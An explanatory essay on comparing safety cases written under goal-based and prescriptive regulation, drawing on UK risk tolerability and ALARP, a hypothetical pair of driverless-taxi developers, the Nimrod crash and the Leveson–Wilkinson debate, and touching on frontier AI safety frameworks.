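# Comparing safety cases when each developer chooses its own methods

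## What a safety case is and what it means to compare two of them

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use in a specific setting. The system might be an oil platform, a railway signalling system, a driverless taxi service or an AI model. The company that builds or runs it normally writes the case, and a regulator or another outside body decides whether to accept it. The approach is largely British in origin. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for AI, it entered formal use in the UK nuclear industry in 1965. Britain's offshore oil industry adopted it after the Piper Alpha platform disaster of 1988, and defence, rail and chemical plants have their own versions. More recently, researchers have begun to apply it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

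Regulators who ask for safety cases usually set a goal and let each company choose how to show it has met that goal. Two companies with similar products can therefore submit safety cases with little in common, one full of accident statistics and the other of engineering calculations. Whether anyone can compare the two depends partly on how the rules work and partly on what "compare" means.

### Rules that fix the means and rules that fix the goal

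*The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) uses the example of a cliff to explain the difference between prescriptive and goal-based rules. A prescriptive rule requires the landowner to install a rail one metre high at the edge. A goal-based rule requires the landowner to prevent people from falling over, which a rail, a thick hedge or a rerouted path might do. An inspector can check the rail with a tape measure. To check the hedge, the inspector has to judge whether it will hold, and the landowner has to make a small safety case by giving reasons for thinking it will.

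British law has long contained both kinds of rule. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) cites regulations from 1965 that banned using a power press after a tool change until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The Factories Act of 1961 required only that dangerous parts of machinery be "securely fenced", and did not specify which parts were dangerous or how to fence them.

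Real regimes mix the two. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, part of an American report on high-hazard industries, notes that a single regime can contain hundreds of rules of different designs. Even one rule can combine the two, for instance by requiring protective equipment (a means) that passes a fire test (a result). The report also points out that a duty to write a safety case is partly prescriptive. The company chooses its own valves and procedures, but it must analyse its hazards and plan how to manage them.

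In the regimes that Wilkinson describes, once the regulator accepts a safety case, the company commits an offence if it doesn't run the installation as the case describes. The company has, in effect, written prescriptive rules for itself. Hopkins (2012), in *Explaining "Safety Case"*, makes a similar point to American readers who think safety cases end prescription: the company must name the technical standards it will follow, and the regulator can then enforce them.

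### Claim, argument and evidence

The British defence standard, as quoted in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), requires a structured argument that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case for safety. *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998) divides such a case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement about some property of the system. It is based on evidence, which can be facts, assumptions, or smaller claims with cases of their own. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

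In an invented safety case for a pressurised tank, the claim is that the tank will not burst if the pump controller fails. The argument is that the tank bursts only above 20 bar, that the relief valve opens at 15 bar, and that the open valve lets gas out faster than the pump can push it in. The evidence is a strength calculation for the tank, test records for the valve and flow figures for the pump. A reader needs the argument to see how the evidence supports the claim, and needs the evidence to have a reason to believe the argument.

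Penny and colleagues further divide evidence into direct and backing evidence. The valve's test record is direct evidence because it bears on the claim itself. A calibration certificate for the pressure gauge in that test is backing evidence because it gives a reason to believe the test record. This distinction matters to outsiders, who often see a test result without the backing evidence that would show whether to trust it. The Ministry of Defence likewise separates the safety case, which includes the whole body of evidence, from the safety case report, which summarises it, so anyone who compares two reports is comparing summaries.

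Arguments also differ in style. Bishop and Bloomfield distinguish deterministic arguments, which apply fixed rules and end in true or false (such as a mathematical proof that software meets its specification), from probabilistic ones, which use statistics and end in a number. Qualitative arguments rely on evidence only indirectly linked to safety, such as staff experience or compliance with a quality standard. The choice depends partly on what evidence exists. The maker of an established design can point to its service record, while the maker of a new design must rely on tests and the care taken in development. Two honest companies may therefore write quite different cases for similar products just because one started earlier.

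A self-assessment can look like a safety case, but it describes a company's practices, such as how it tests, whom it trains and what it does after a crash. In the United States, developers of automated driving systems (hardware and software that can do the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions) publish Voluntary Safety Self-Assessments for regulators and the public. Every sentence in such a document can be true even if the vehicle is not safe enough, because describing good practices is not the same as arguing that the vehicle is safe enough.

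In a frontier safety framework, by contrast, an AI developer names levels of dangerous ability, known as capability thresholds, and states in advance which safeguards it will add if a model reaches one. The developer can keep all of these promises and still have no argument that the model it is running today is safe. The distinction is not always sharp, since a framework may, for example, commit the developer to writing a safety case before it releases a model.

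### How safe is safe enough

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines the aim of an AI safety case as showing that deploying or operating the system does not pose unacceptable risk. This definition does not specify what counts as unacceptable. An acceptance criterion does so by stating the level or test that a risk must meet. It can be a number, such as a maximum yearly chance of death, or a comparison with a risk people already live with, such as that of human driving. It can also be a rule about how much effort the company must make.

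British safety law mainly judges companies by their efforts to reduce risks, which must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under the test the Court of Appeal set in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* in 1949, a company may leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it takes are in "gross disproportion" to the risk it averts. *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains that spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not. Between these extremes, the test favours safety, so a precaution can be compulsory even if it costs more than its benefits are worth. In most cases, inspectors check whether the company follows recognised good practice instead of weighing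 costs against risks.

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sets numerical limits around this test, dividing risks into three regions. It rules out unacceptable risks whatever their benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons. Broadly acceptable risks are so small that the regulator does not usually ask for further reductions. Tolerable risks lie between the two, and people put up with them for some benefit, provided that the company keeps them ALARP. The table compares HSE's boundaries for an individual's yearly risk of death with some actual British rates, based on the 126 worker deaths HSE (2026) reported for 2025/26.

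| Yearly risk of death for one person | In powers of ten | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻³ | Upper limit of the tolerable region for workers |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Upper limit for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them |
| about 1 in 12,400 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ | Actual rate in farming, forestry and fishing |
| about 1 in 270,000 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | Actual average for all workers |
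| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁶ | Boundary of the broadly acceptable region |

Safety documents often give such figures as powers of ten. A frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year means 1 in 100,000 a year. If 100,000 workers each run that risk of death, about one will die each year on average. Over a forty-year career, a single worker's risk adds up to about 1 in 2,500. If the figure describes an accident at a plant, one would expect about one such accident a century among 1,000 identical plants, and it could happen at any of them at any time.

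Nobody can confirm a frequency like that by observation. Penny and colleagues, writing about air traffic software, put the limit of convincing testing at a mean time before failure of about 100,000 hours, or a little over eleven years of continuous running. A claim of one failure in 100,000 years is nearly 9,000 times stronger. Analysts have to make up the difference with models, component data and judgement, and two competent teams may well do this differently.

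HSE calls its boundaries guidelines, not rigid benchmarks. The upper limits date from HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), and HSE conceded in the 2001 document that they "rarely bite", because most British industries do much better. Nearly everyone therefore meets the numerical limits, and the result of the test mostly depends on ALARP, which has no number. HSE (2025) is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors and moving the tolerability framework onto web pages, but does not intend to change the framework's principles.

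### Three meanings of "compare"

Someone who asks for a comparison of two safety cases may want an answer to any of these questions:

- Does each system pass the same test? This calls for one acceptance criterion and two separate verdicts.
- Which system is safer? This calls for a ranking, with both risks on one scale and estimates precise enough for the difference to show.
- Can an outsider check each claim? This depends on whether someone with access to the evidence could show the claim to be false, if it is false.

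A yes to one of these questions doesn't imply a yes to the others. HSE accepts that it may not be reasonably practicable to bring older plant up to modern standards, so an old oil platform and a new one can both be ALARP even though the old one is more dangerous. A common yardstick doesn't always allow a ranking either. HSE's latest fatality statistics come with a model that compares 35 other countries with Great Britain, but HSE warns against using it to rank those countries or compare them with one another. It is also possible to rank systems whose safety documents outsiders can't verify, as an insurer could do for two taxi fleets using confidential claims data.

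A regulator that grants licences needs the common test to decide whether each applicant is safe enough, and it needs the ability to check so that it can catch mistakes. It can usually do without the ranking, since it has no reason to refuse the less safe of two platforms if both are safe enough. Penny and colleagues describe the regulator's task in this way. Companies may rely on any of a large number of technical standards, and the regulator must secure "parity of assurance" whichever one they pick. Penny and colleagues' solution is to define the bounds of an acceptable argument for each goal, and to demand more rigorous evidence where more is at stake, on a scale from one to five. The scheme does not rank the companies' systems by safety.

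ALARP involves little ranking of companies against each other. It relies on good practice, which comes from what other companies do, but inspectors compare a company's precautions with an agreed standard, not its risk with a competitor's. HSE also tells inspectors that a stricter standard does not become compulsory just because a few employers have adopted it.

Checking is harder to do without. Hopkins cites the crash of a British Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. The Air Force had approved the Nimrod's safety case internally, with no independent challenge, and the case had missed the hazards that led to the crash. Checking can also take a lot of work. Bishop and Bloomfield report that assessing the software of one Canadian reactor protection system took around 50 person-years, probably more than writing the software did.

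Ranking matters more to anyone who must choose, such as a city with one contract to award, an insurer, or a passenger deciding between two apps.

### Developers A and B

Suppose two companies want to run driverless taxis in the same city. Developer A claims that its cars have fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers, and Developer B claims that its cars have passed 10,000 simulated scenarios. Both claims may be true, and Bishop and Bloomfield list both field experience and simulated experience as legitimate sources of evidence. But the claims alone do not show which developer's cars are safer, or even whether both would pass the same test.

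Developer A has left out the number of miles its cars drove. Suppose human drivers in the city have one injury crash per million miles and A's cars have had one in two million miles, which is half the human rate. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would average two crashes over that distance, but would have one or none about 41% of the time by luck. Ten crashes in 20 million miles is the same rate, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would do that well only about 1% of the time.

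A also needs to say which human drivers it means (for example, those on the same streets at the same hours), what counts as an injury crash, whether a safety driver was on board, and which version of the software was running. Penny and colleagues make it a separate objective that all evidence should come from a known version of the software. If A's miles come from last year's version, A needs to argue that the updates since then have not made the software less safe.

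B's claim doesn't connect its test results to failures per mile on the road. Suppose, generously, that the 10,000 scenarios are a random sample of the difficult situations that cars meet in the city. With no failures in 10,000 trials, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. To turn that into a rate per mile, a reader has to know how often a car meets such a situation. The same test record gives an upper limit of 0.3 failures per million miles if that happens once every 1,000 miles, and 30 if it happens once every 10 miles.

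B also needs an estimate of the share of failures that injure someone. B probably did not draw its scenarios at random. It would have to explain how it chose them, what counted as a pass, whether engineers had tuned the software on the same scenarios, and why anyone should believe that the simulator predicts what a real car will do.

Before anyone can compare the two, both developers have to state their results for the same streets, speeds and weather, with the same definition of harm and a range of uncertainty. They also need the same unit of exposure. For example, HSE noted in its nuclear document that comparing the risks of air, road and rail travel requires counting deaths per kilometre or per journey. Finally, both developers need the same acceptance criterion, such as "fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers on these streets, with 95% confidence".

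With that criterion, a regulator could judge A once A's cars had driven enough miles. B would also need an argument linking its scenario results to crash rates. If both passed, the regulator could license both without knowing which was safer. Finding that out might take far more driving. Neither developer would have to adopt the other's method for an outsider to check its claim. The outsider could check A's claim against mileage logs and crash reports, and B's against the scenario files, the pass rule and a new run of the simulator.

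There are four main positions on how much of this a regulator should fix in advance. Some hold that the regulator should set the goal and let each developer choose its methods, because the developer knows its own system best. Others want the regulator to prescribe methods and measures, so that the same number means the same thing in every document. A third group would fix the structure of the document, including the claims it must contain and the criteria they must meet, but let developers choose their methods. A fourth would give documents less weight and compare results, such as crashes and injuries, once the systems are in use.

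## The case for letting each developer choose its methods

Much of the argument for leaving methods to companies comes from a committee that the British government set up under Lord Robens in 1970, when about 1,000 people a year were dying at work. In *Safety and Health at Work* (Robens and colleagues, 1972), the committee counted nine groups of safety statutes with nearly 500 sets of detailed regulations under them, and said the most basic fault was "simply that there is too much law". It wanted regulations to state objectives and leave methods to separate codes and guidance, which are easier to revise. Parliament acted on the report by passing the Health and Safety at Work Act in 1974. According to History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens*, admirers and critics agree that the report led to fundamental change, though the critics call its philosophy naive.

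Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, gave the approach an American name and a theory. They distinguish rules that fix the means, rules that fix the result, and management-based rules, which require a company to plan by looking for hazards, choosing controls and checking that they work. A duty to write a safety case is management-based, as are the food safety rules that American meat and poultry plants have followed since the late 1990s. Each plant must find the points in its process where it can remove or reduce contamination, set a limit for each point, and record whether it stays within those limits. The government tests samples for bacteria but doesn't choose the points or the limits.

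### The company knows its own system

Robens and his colleagues placed the main responsibility for accidents on "those who create the risks and those who work with them". Coglianese and Lazer add that these people know the most about those risks. A company knows things that an inspector who visits once a year doesn't, such as which machines are unreliable, which staff are new and what happened the last time someone changed the process. Companies also differ, so a single required method would suit few of them. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote hazard rules for fruit juice, it observed that no two processors used the same source of ingredients, the same technique or identical buildings.

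A regulator that can easily measure results can set a limit on them instead of using management-based rules, but some results, such as explosions at chemical plants, are too rare for this to work. Coglianese and Lazer therefore think the case for management-based rules is strongest where companies differ widely and results are hard to measure.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI fits this description because it has so many uses and changes so fast. Their example is a rule that bans developers from using any data on race. A model can still learn to discriminate from postcodes, which often correlate with race, and the ban may stop the developer from finding out. They accept some fixed tests, such as holding an AI-assisted brake to the same test as any other brake.

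But a company may not want to report a hazard it knows about, or even to look for hazards. Coglianese and Lazer show why with a calculation. Suppose a company expects a 10% chance that a study of its plant will find a way to save $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 to the company on average, so the company will go ahead if the study costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that the study will uncover a hazard that the regulator will make the company spend $2 million to fix. The company now loses $100,000 on average, even before paying for the study, so it does better not to do the study. A regulator therefore has to enforce the search for hazards as well as the repairs.

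Experience with the meat rules suggests this problem is real. The US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, under 1% of those it inspects, and found significant violations in 44. In 42 of them, the fault was an incomplete hazard analysis, a task that companies are supposed to do better than regulators.

### Fixed rules go out of date

In 1972 British law still contained rules from 1903 on cutting files by hand, and rules from 1921 for a way of making lead compounds that nobody used any more. Replacing such rules was slow. Robens and his colleagues found that new factory regulations had recently taken an average of five years to go from first draft to final form, and that one set had taken fifteen. A rule on testing AI models that took five years to write would come far too late.

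The committee also reported a case where it thought fixed rules had worked. After the 1965 rules on inspecting power presses took effect, reported accidents at the machines they covered fell from 503 in 1964 to 159 in 1971. The committee could not prove that the rules caused the fall, but thought the evidence was strong. Power presses were much alike from one factory to the next, and the ways they injured people were well known. Coglianese and Lazer's theory favours fixed rules in this situation, where companies are similar and their technology is stable.

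### Obeying rules and owning the risk

A company that has met every rule may think its safety work is finished. Robens and his colleagues believed detailed law encouraged this attitude by leading people to see safety as the inspector's job. They cited a survey in which factory inspectors watched 140 construction sites for six months in 1966. The sites had 270 reportable accidents, and the inspectors attributed only 50 to clear breaches of regulations. Perfect compliance might have prevented about a fifth of them. The inspectors thought more rules would not have helped, because most of the accidents came from working habits, untidy sites and human error.

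The safety case is meant to change this attitude by making the company explain itself. Allison (1995), then head of Britain's offshore safety regulator, wrote in *Nearing The "Sunny Uplands" of Robens' Self Regulation* that the new goal-setting regulations, which Lord Cullen's inquiry into Piper Alpha had recommended, "force operators to think, to assess and justify what is being done". An operator that has to give reasons for choosing one control over another can't answer that the regulator told it to. Coglianese and Lazer add that managers are more likely to find their own rules reasonable, and so to follow them.

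A Massachusetts law offers some evidence that planning can change behaviour by itself. It requires companies that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but not to carry out the plan. About 80% of the facilities in one survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. That is a low standard, and the companies were reporting on themselves. The state partly credited the law for an 87% fall in toxic emissions during the 1990s, but several nearby states without such a law also beat the national average.

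Companies can also produce a safety case without thinking through the risks. The official review of the Nimrod crash called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", as Hopkins reports, and accused the people responsible of "incompetence, complacency and cynicism".

### Does a variety of methods protect anyone?

Every method of finding hazards misses some. If a regulator prescribes one method before anyone knows its weaknesses, the whole industry may miss the same hazards. Letting developers choose their methods seems to protect against this, but how much depends on what happens to their findings.

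Suppose developers A and B run similar systems with the same 100 hazards. Two methods are available, and each misses 10% of hazards. The methods are independent, so on average each also misses 10% of the hazards that the other misses. A developer that applies both methods therefore misses an average of 1% of hazards. The table shows the average results for different choices, assuming that two developers who use the same method miss the same hazards.

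| Choice of methods | Hazards each developer misses | Hazards both miss | Hazards each misses after they share findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the same method | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Each uses a different method | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Both use both methods | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Using different methods doesn't make either system safer on average until the developers share their findings. A's passengers face 10 unnoticed hazards whichever method B uses. But when B uses a different method, it has usually found the hazards that A missed. On average, 9 of A's 10 are on B's list, and 9 of B's 10 are on A's. If someone compares the lists and passes the findings on, each developer is left with an average of one unnoticed hazard. If both had used the same method, comparing the lists would have revealed nothing new.

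The real numbers are probably worse. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compares two methods on a London service that monitors patients taking the blood-thinning drug warfarin. Two groups of five staff, matched by profession, worked from the same diagram of the service on the same day. One group spent two hours asking "what if?" at each step and found 61 risks. The other spent six hours on a more formal analysis of how each step could fail and found 72. Each group found less than half of the risks on the other's list. If the lists are a fair guide to all the risks, each method missed more than half. Two independent methods that each miss half the hazards would together still miss a quarter.

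The experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the methods, because the people and the time allowed also differed. Potts and colleagues mention an earlier study in which two groups applied the same method to the same process and found few risks in common. This weakens the argument for free choice, because two developers may well overlook different hazards even if the regulator makes them use the same method. Potts and colleagues recommend using several methods on one system, which corresponds to the bottom row of the table. A regulator could get that result by requiring every developer to use both methods, if it knew which two to require.

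Sharing findings is also hard when every company works in its own way. In Massachusetts the companies' plans are confidential, so one company can't learn from another's. The Department of Agriculture couldn't keep track of repeated violations at meat plants, partly because it had no uniform criteria for recognising them. Coglianese and Lazer think one reason was that each violation depended on the circumstances of the plant. They believe a flexible common vocabulary could solve the problem, but somebody has to design it. The benefit of using different methods therefore depends on companies sharing at least the terms they use to describe hazards. Coglianese and Crum suggest a related remedy for AI, a compulsory central system for reporting incidents.

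### What the approach needs in order to work

Hopkins supports safety cases, but he thinks many countries have gone wrong by passing a safety case law and doing nothing more. He says a working system needs five features. One is a duty to find hazards and plan controls for them, and the other four make that duty effective. American chemical plants and offshore operators already had the duty when he wrote.

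The company must make its case to a regulator that can reject it. American plants have to analyse their hazards, but nobody has to approve the analysis before they start up. The flexible American template for driverless-car self-assessments is weaker still, because companies don't have to submit an assessment.

**The regulator must be competent, independent and well funded.** Its staff must be able to argue with a company's risk managers as equals, and Hopkins says this means paying them much more than regulators usually do. They also have to visit sites and check that the controls in the safety case exist and work. Hopkins was dismayed by newspaper reports that the head of the American offshore regulator planned to do "very few audits".

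Employees help prepare the safety case, and inspectors consult their elected representatives. Workers may know when people don't follow the written procedure. Hopkins notes that unions often complain that companies and regulators don't involve workers properly.

Under a general legal duty, a company must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, whether or not a specific rule applies. Hopkins shows why this matters with a case from 2009, when the American workplace safety regulator proposed fining BP $87 million for failing to make improvements after a disaster at its Texas City refinery. One question was whether old relief valves had to meet an industry standard. BP replied that the standard was only a recommended practice, and that existing valves at most American refineries didn't meet it either. Hopkins argues that this reply would not have helped under a general duty, because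 the question would have been whether BP had done everything reasonably practicable.

Even with all five features in place, it is hard to prove that the approach prevents disasters. Hopkins cites a 2006 study, commissioned by the Health and Safety Executive, that found no direct evidence that Britain's onshore major-hazard rules had reduced the risk of major accidents. The researchers said they wouldn't expect any, since such accidents are so rare. Hopkins relies instead on expert opinion, which is mostly favourable but comes largely from people who work within the system.

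The evidence is better for more common harms. After the meat rules came in, the share of samples with Salmonella fell by 10% to 60%, depending on the product, though other causes may have contributed. Coglianese and Crum cite later studies that found toxic air pollution was lower in states with planning laws and foodborne illnesses fell after food safety planning became compulsory.

### Telling a new method from a weak one

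The main objection is that a regulator may not be able to tell a novel method from a poor one. Coglianese and Lazer concede much of this. A regulator that knows too little about an industry to write good rules for it may also know too little to judge the companies' plans. The meat inspectors, for example, were always in the plants and could check whether a company was following its plan, but they lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought reviewing all the plans in their areas could take up to five more years. Allison describes a similar change offshore, where inspectors who had worked almost from a checklist now had to make "difficult professional judgements" about a complex industry.

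One reply is to put the burden of proof on the company. The FDA publishes detailed guidance for fish processors and says that a plan based on it will probably be acceptable. A processor may use other controls if it shows scientifically that they make the product equally safe. The inspector can compare these controls with those in the guidance, and can reject them if the processor's evidence falls short. Robens and his colleagues praised a similar arrangement for asbestos, in which the regulation set the goal of preventing dangerous exposure to dust and the inspectors gave the figures they would apply in a separate note.

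Coglianese and Lazer also warn that companies may come to treat the guidance as compulsory, which would leave them no real choice of method. The arrangement also requires an accepted method to serve as the benchmark, and there is none when a product is too new. The regulator could still ask the company to try its method on an older system whose hazards are well known, but success there would not show that the method can find new kinds of hazard.

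## The case for prescribing methods and measures

A regulator that can't tell a good method from a poor one could instead prescribe one for every company. Supporters of prescribing methods say that when companies each choose their own way of showing safety, the regulator can't weigh their claims. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) names Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as probably the most prominent critic of safety cases. Rena Steinzor, an American law professor, has also raised legal and practical objections to them.

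### How authors come to find what they look for

Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, objects that asking someone to argue that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias, the habit of seeking evidence for a conclusion already reached and ignoring evidence against it. For example, even an honest engineer who has to show that a pump is safe may look for a reason to discount a bad test result, such as a faulty sensor, without looking as hard for faults in the tests that went well. The engineer may then stop work once the argument seems complete.

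Letting developers choose their own methods can increase this bias. Suppose a test passes 95% of safe systems but also 20% of unsafe ones, and half of all systems are unsafe. If the regulator names the test in advance, about 17% of the systems that pass are unsafe. If each developer instead runs five independent tests of this quality and reports only one that the system passed, an unsafe system has a 67% chance of passing at least one, and a safe system is almost certain to. About 40% of the systems with a reported pass are then unsafe, although every reported result is true. Prescribing the test would solve this problem, but requiring developers to report all five results would also help a great deal.

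Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have shown it to be "extremely difficult, or even impossible" to keep confirmation bias out of a safety case. White (2014), who has written several safety cases, accepts in the mailing-list post *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* that an author sets out to argue that the system is safe, but questions whether that is confirmation bias. White has a point, since an engineer can expect good results and still record every bad one, but someone who reads only the finished argument can't tell whether the engineer recorded them all.

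Leveson also objects to companies building a system first and arguing for its safety later. By then the design is expensive to change, so the safety case's author has more reason to defend it. Companies can avoid this by writing the safety case at the design stage and using its hazard analysis to modify the design, as Australian offshore operators do, according to *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021).

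### The Nimrod safety case

The critics' main example is the loss of a Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, over Afghanistan. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss for the UK government in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints his executive summary.

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in the air after refuelling from another plane, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, explains that a duct carried hot air between the Nimrod's engines so that the crew could shut them down and restart them in flight. The duct, at about 400 degrees, ran close to fuel pipes through the bottom of a bay where fuel could collect. The bay had no fire suppression system. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited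 on the ducting. The danger had built up in three steps, as the manufacturers fitted the original duct in about 1969, added a cooling system to it in about 1979, and installed permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989.

Military regulations made safety cases compulsory in September 2002. Work on the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft lasted from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Many of the people involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

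BAE listed the risk of a fire from the duct as Hazard H73. But it left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was in both groups. At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards remained open. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session.

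Nobody who should have checked the work did. The project team had put a fairly junior person in charge, did not read BAE's reports carefully, and never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case. QinetiQ sent someone inadequately briefed to the crucial meeting, and later signed off BAE's work without having read any of the reports. The project team then classed H73 as "Tolerable". The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base took no part, and very few knew the safety case existed. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call".

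BAE replied that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Most of the wreckage did disappear, but Haddon-Cave relied on the Air Force's own inquiry, and British and American air safety bodies confirmed its main findings.

According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, Leveson treats the Nimrod as an example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to achieve it. Confirmation bias helps explain why they thought the aircraft was safe, but not why QinetiQ approved reports it hadn't read. Prescribing a better way of finding hazards would probably not have helped with hazard H73, because BAE had already found it. A rule against signing off a safety case with open hazards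 would have stopped the process in 2004 if anyone had enforced it, and checking compliance would have taken no expertise.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but improve them. He listed a dozen faults in the military ones, including obscure language, arguments that were "self-fulfilling prophesies", and audits that looked at process instead of substance. He proposed making them shorter, bringing them in-house, involving front-line staff and renaming them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would stop assuming safety. The UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records that the government responded by creating a military aviation authority. Military aircraft still have safety cases, and the UK government's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on preparing them, has a chapter on pitfalls that draws on Nimrod.

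### Leveson's charges and Wilkinson's reply

Peter Wilkinson worked on the offshore safety case regime at HSE from 1991 to 2001 and later advised the US Chemical Safety Board on its investigation of Deepwater Horizon, the 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. His *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation: A review*, written in 2011 and revised in 2014, answers Leveson point by point.

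Leveson's boldest claim is that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson replies that she gives no source and that the published North Sea data don't support the claim. He is right that it lacks support, but he can't show that safety cases lowered the rate. The HSE figures he cites start in the late 1990s, several years after the regime began, so they can't be used to compare rates before and after. He also concedes that injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of a major accident. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who study safety cases, acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence of the benefits of safety cases.

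Wilkinson accepts Leveson's point about confirmation bias but complains that she pays too little attention to the regulator's role. His remedy is a regulator that challenges each case rigorously. Leveson is right about the problem, and Wilkinson's remedy only works if the regulator is strong. He also objects that she relies too heavily on the Nimrod, which he considers a seriously flawed example. That objection is fair, because the companies he regulated had to convince a separate regulator, whereas the ministry that flew the Nimrod approved the safety case itself, with QinetiQ as its adviser.

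Wilkinson has the stronger argument about the difficulty of producing evidence that something is safe. He says prescriptive rules have the same problem, since they in effect tell companies that following them will make a system safe. Rushby explains in *Safety Cases for Certification* that standards usually specify the evidence but not the claims it should support. Aircraft software developers, for example, measure how thoroughly their tests exercise a program's logic. Rushby asks whether a high score is evidence of good testing or of good requirements. According to *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, the committee behind a standard presumably debates a safety argument for all the systems the standard covers, but it generally doesn't write the argument down. A company can then comply without knowing what its evidence is supposed to prove.

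Leveson compares safety cases with the way the US Navy manages its nuclear submarines. Wilkinson answers that a single organisation runs a few classes of submarine, while many companies run offshore installations that differ widely in design and risk. He is right about offshore oil, but his answer implies that prescription can work where products are alike, as it apparently did with British power presses.

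The two also disagree about motives, though both may be right about their own country. Leveson links the American interest in performance-based rules to pressure from the companies that needed certificates. Wilkinson says British safety cases came from Lord Cullen's inquiry into Piper Alpha, and that companies found them neither cheap nor easy.

Wilkinson would have liked Leveson to quote more from a 2003 study for HSE by the Vectra Group, a consultancy. The study found "good support" for the view that safety case rules improved how companies identify and control hazards. But it reviewed literature on perceived benefits, not accident records, and reported mixed views on whether safety culture had improved. Wilkinson finds most of Leveson's recommendations sensible and says mature regimes already follow them. The two still disagree mainly about how far to trust regulators to enforce good practice.

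### Steinzor's objections

After Deepwater Horizon, some experts urged the United States to adopt the British offshore system. Steinzor (2011) argues against this in *Lessons from the North Sea*, partly because outsiders can't read the safety cases. Only the company, its consultants, the regulator and, in limited circumstances, a worker representative may see a whole one, whereas American air and water pollution permits are public. Outsiders therefore can't compare safety cases, whatever methods they use. But a regulator could require companies to publish them without prescribing a method.

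Steinzor also thinks the British tolerate too much risk. She compares HSE's upper limit for workers, a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000, with a US Supreme Court opinion from 1980. The court suggested that a reasonable person might well consider it a significant risk if regularly breathing petrol vapour had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being fatal. The British limit is laxer than this comparison suggests, because a risk of 1 in 1,000 every year adds up to about 44 in 1,000 over a 45-year career. However, companies below the limit must still meet the ALARP test.

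She also says that British rules cap spending at £1 million per life saved, about $1.58 million at the time, while the US Environmental Protection Agency used a value of $8.8 million. But earlier in the article, she says the offshore guidance sets the threshold at six times the £1 million value of a life. That is about $9.5 million, slightly more than the American figure.

Her best evidence is an HSE audit of 100 offshore installations, published in 2007. The physical plant was in a "poor" state at more than half of them. Ventilation systems that should keep gas out of the crew's refuge failed to some degree in 64% of tests. Many of the companies' performance standards were generic, with no measurable limit such as the longest time a valve may take to close. One company used the same standard on installations with different equipment. Without a limit such as 30 seconds, an inspector can't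 check whether a valve closes quickly enough. This is a strong argument for requiring measurable limits, though each company could still set the figures for its own equipment.

Steinzor's injury figures are weaker evidence. Drilling contractors reported lost-time injuries more often in European waters than in American waters in each year from 2007 to 2009. But over those three years, the European rate for all recorded injuries was lower, and one worker died in European waters compared with five in American waters. The contractors submitted the figures voluntarily, nobody audited them, and the European figures covered more than the British sector. Steinzor also warns that such injuries are a poor guide to the risk of a disaster.

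Instead of safety cases, she would require the best available fail-safe equipment, train workers to use it, publish the compliance documents, and impose strong civil and criminal liability.

### What prescription offers

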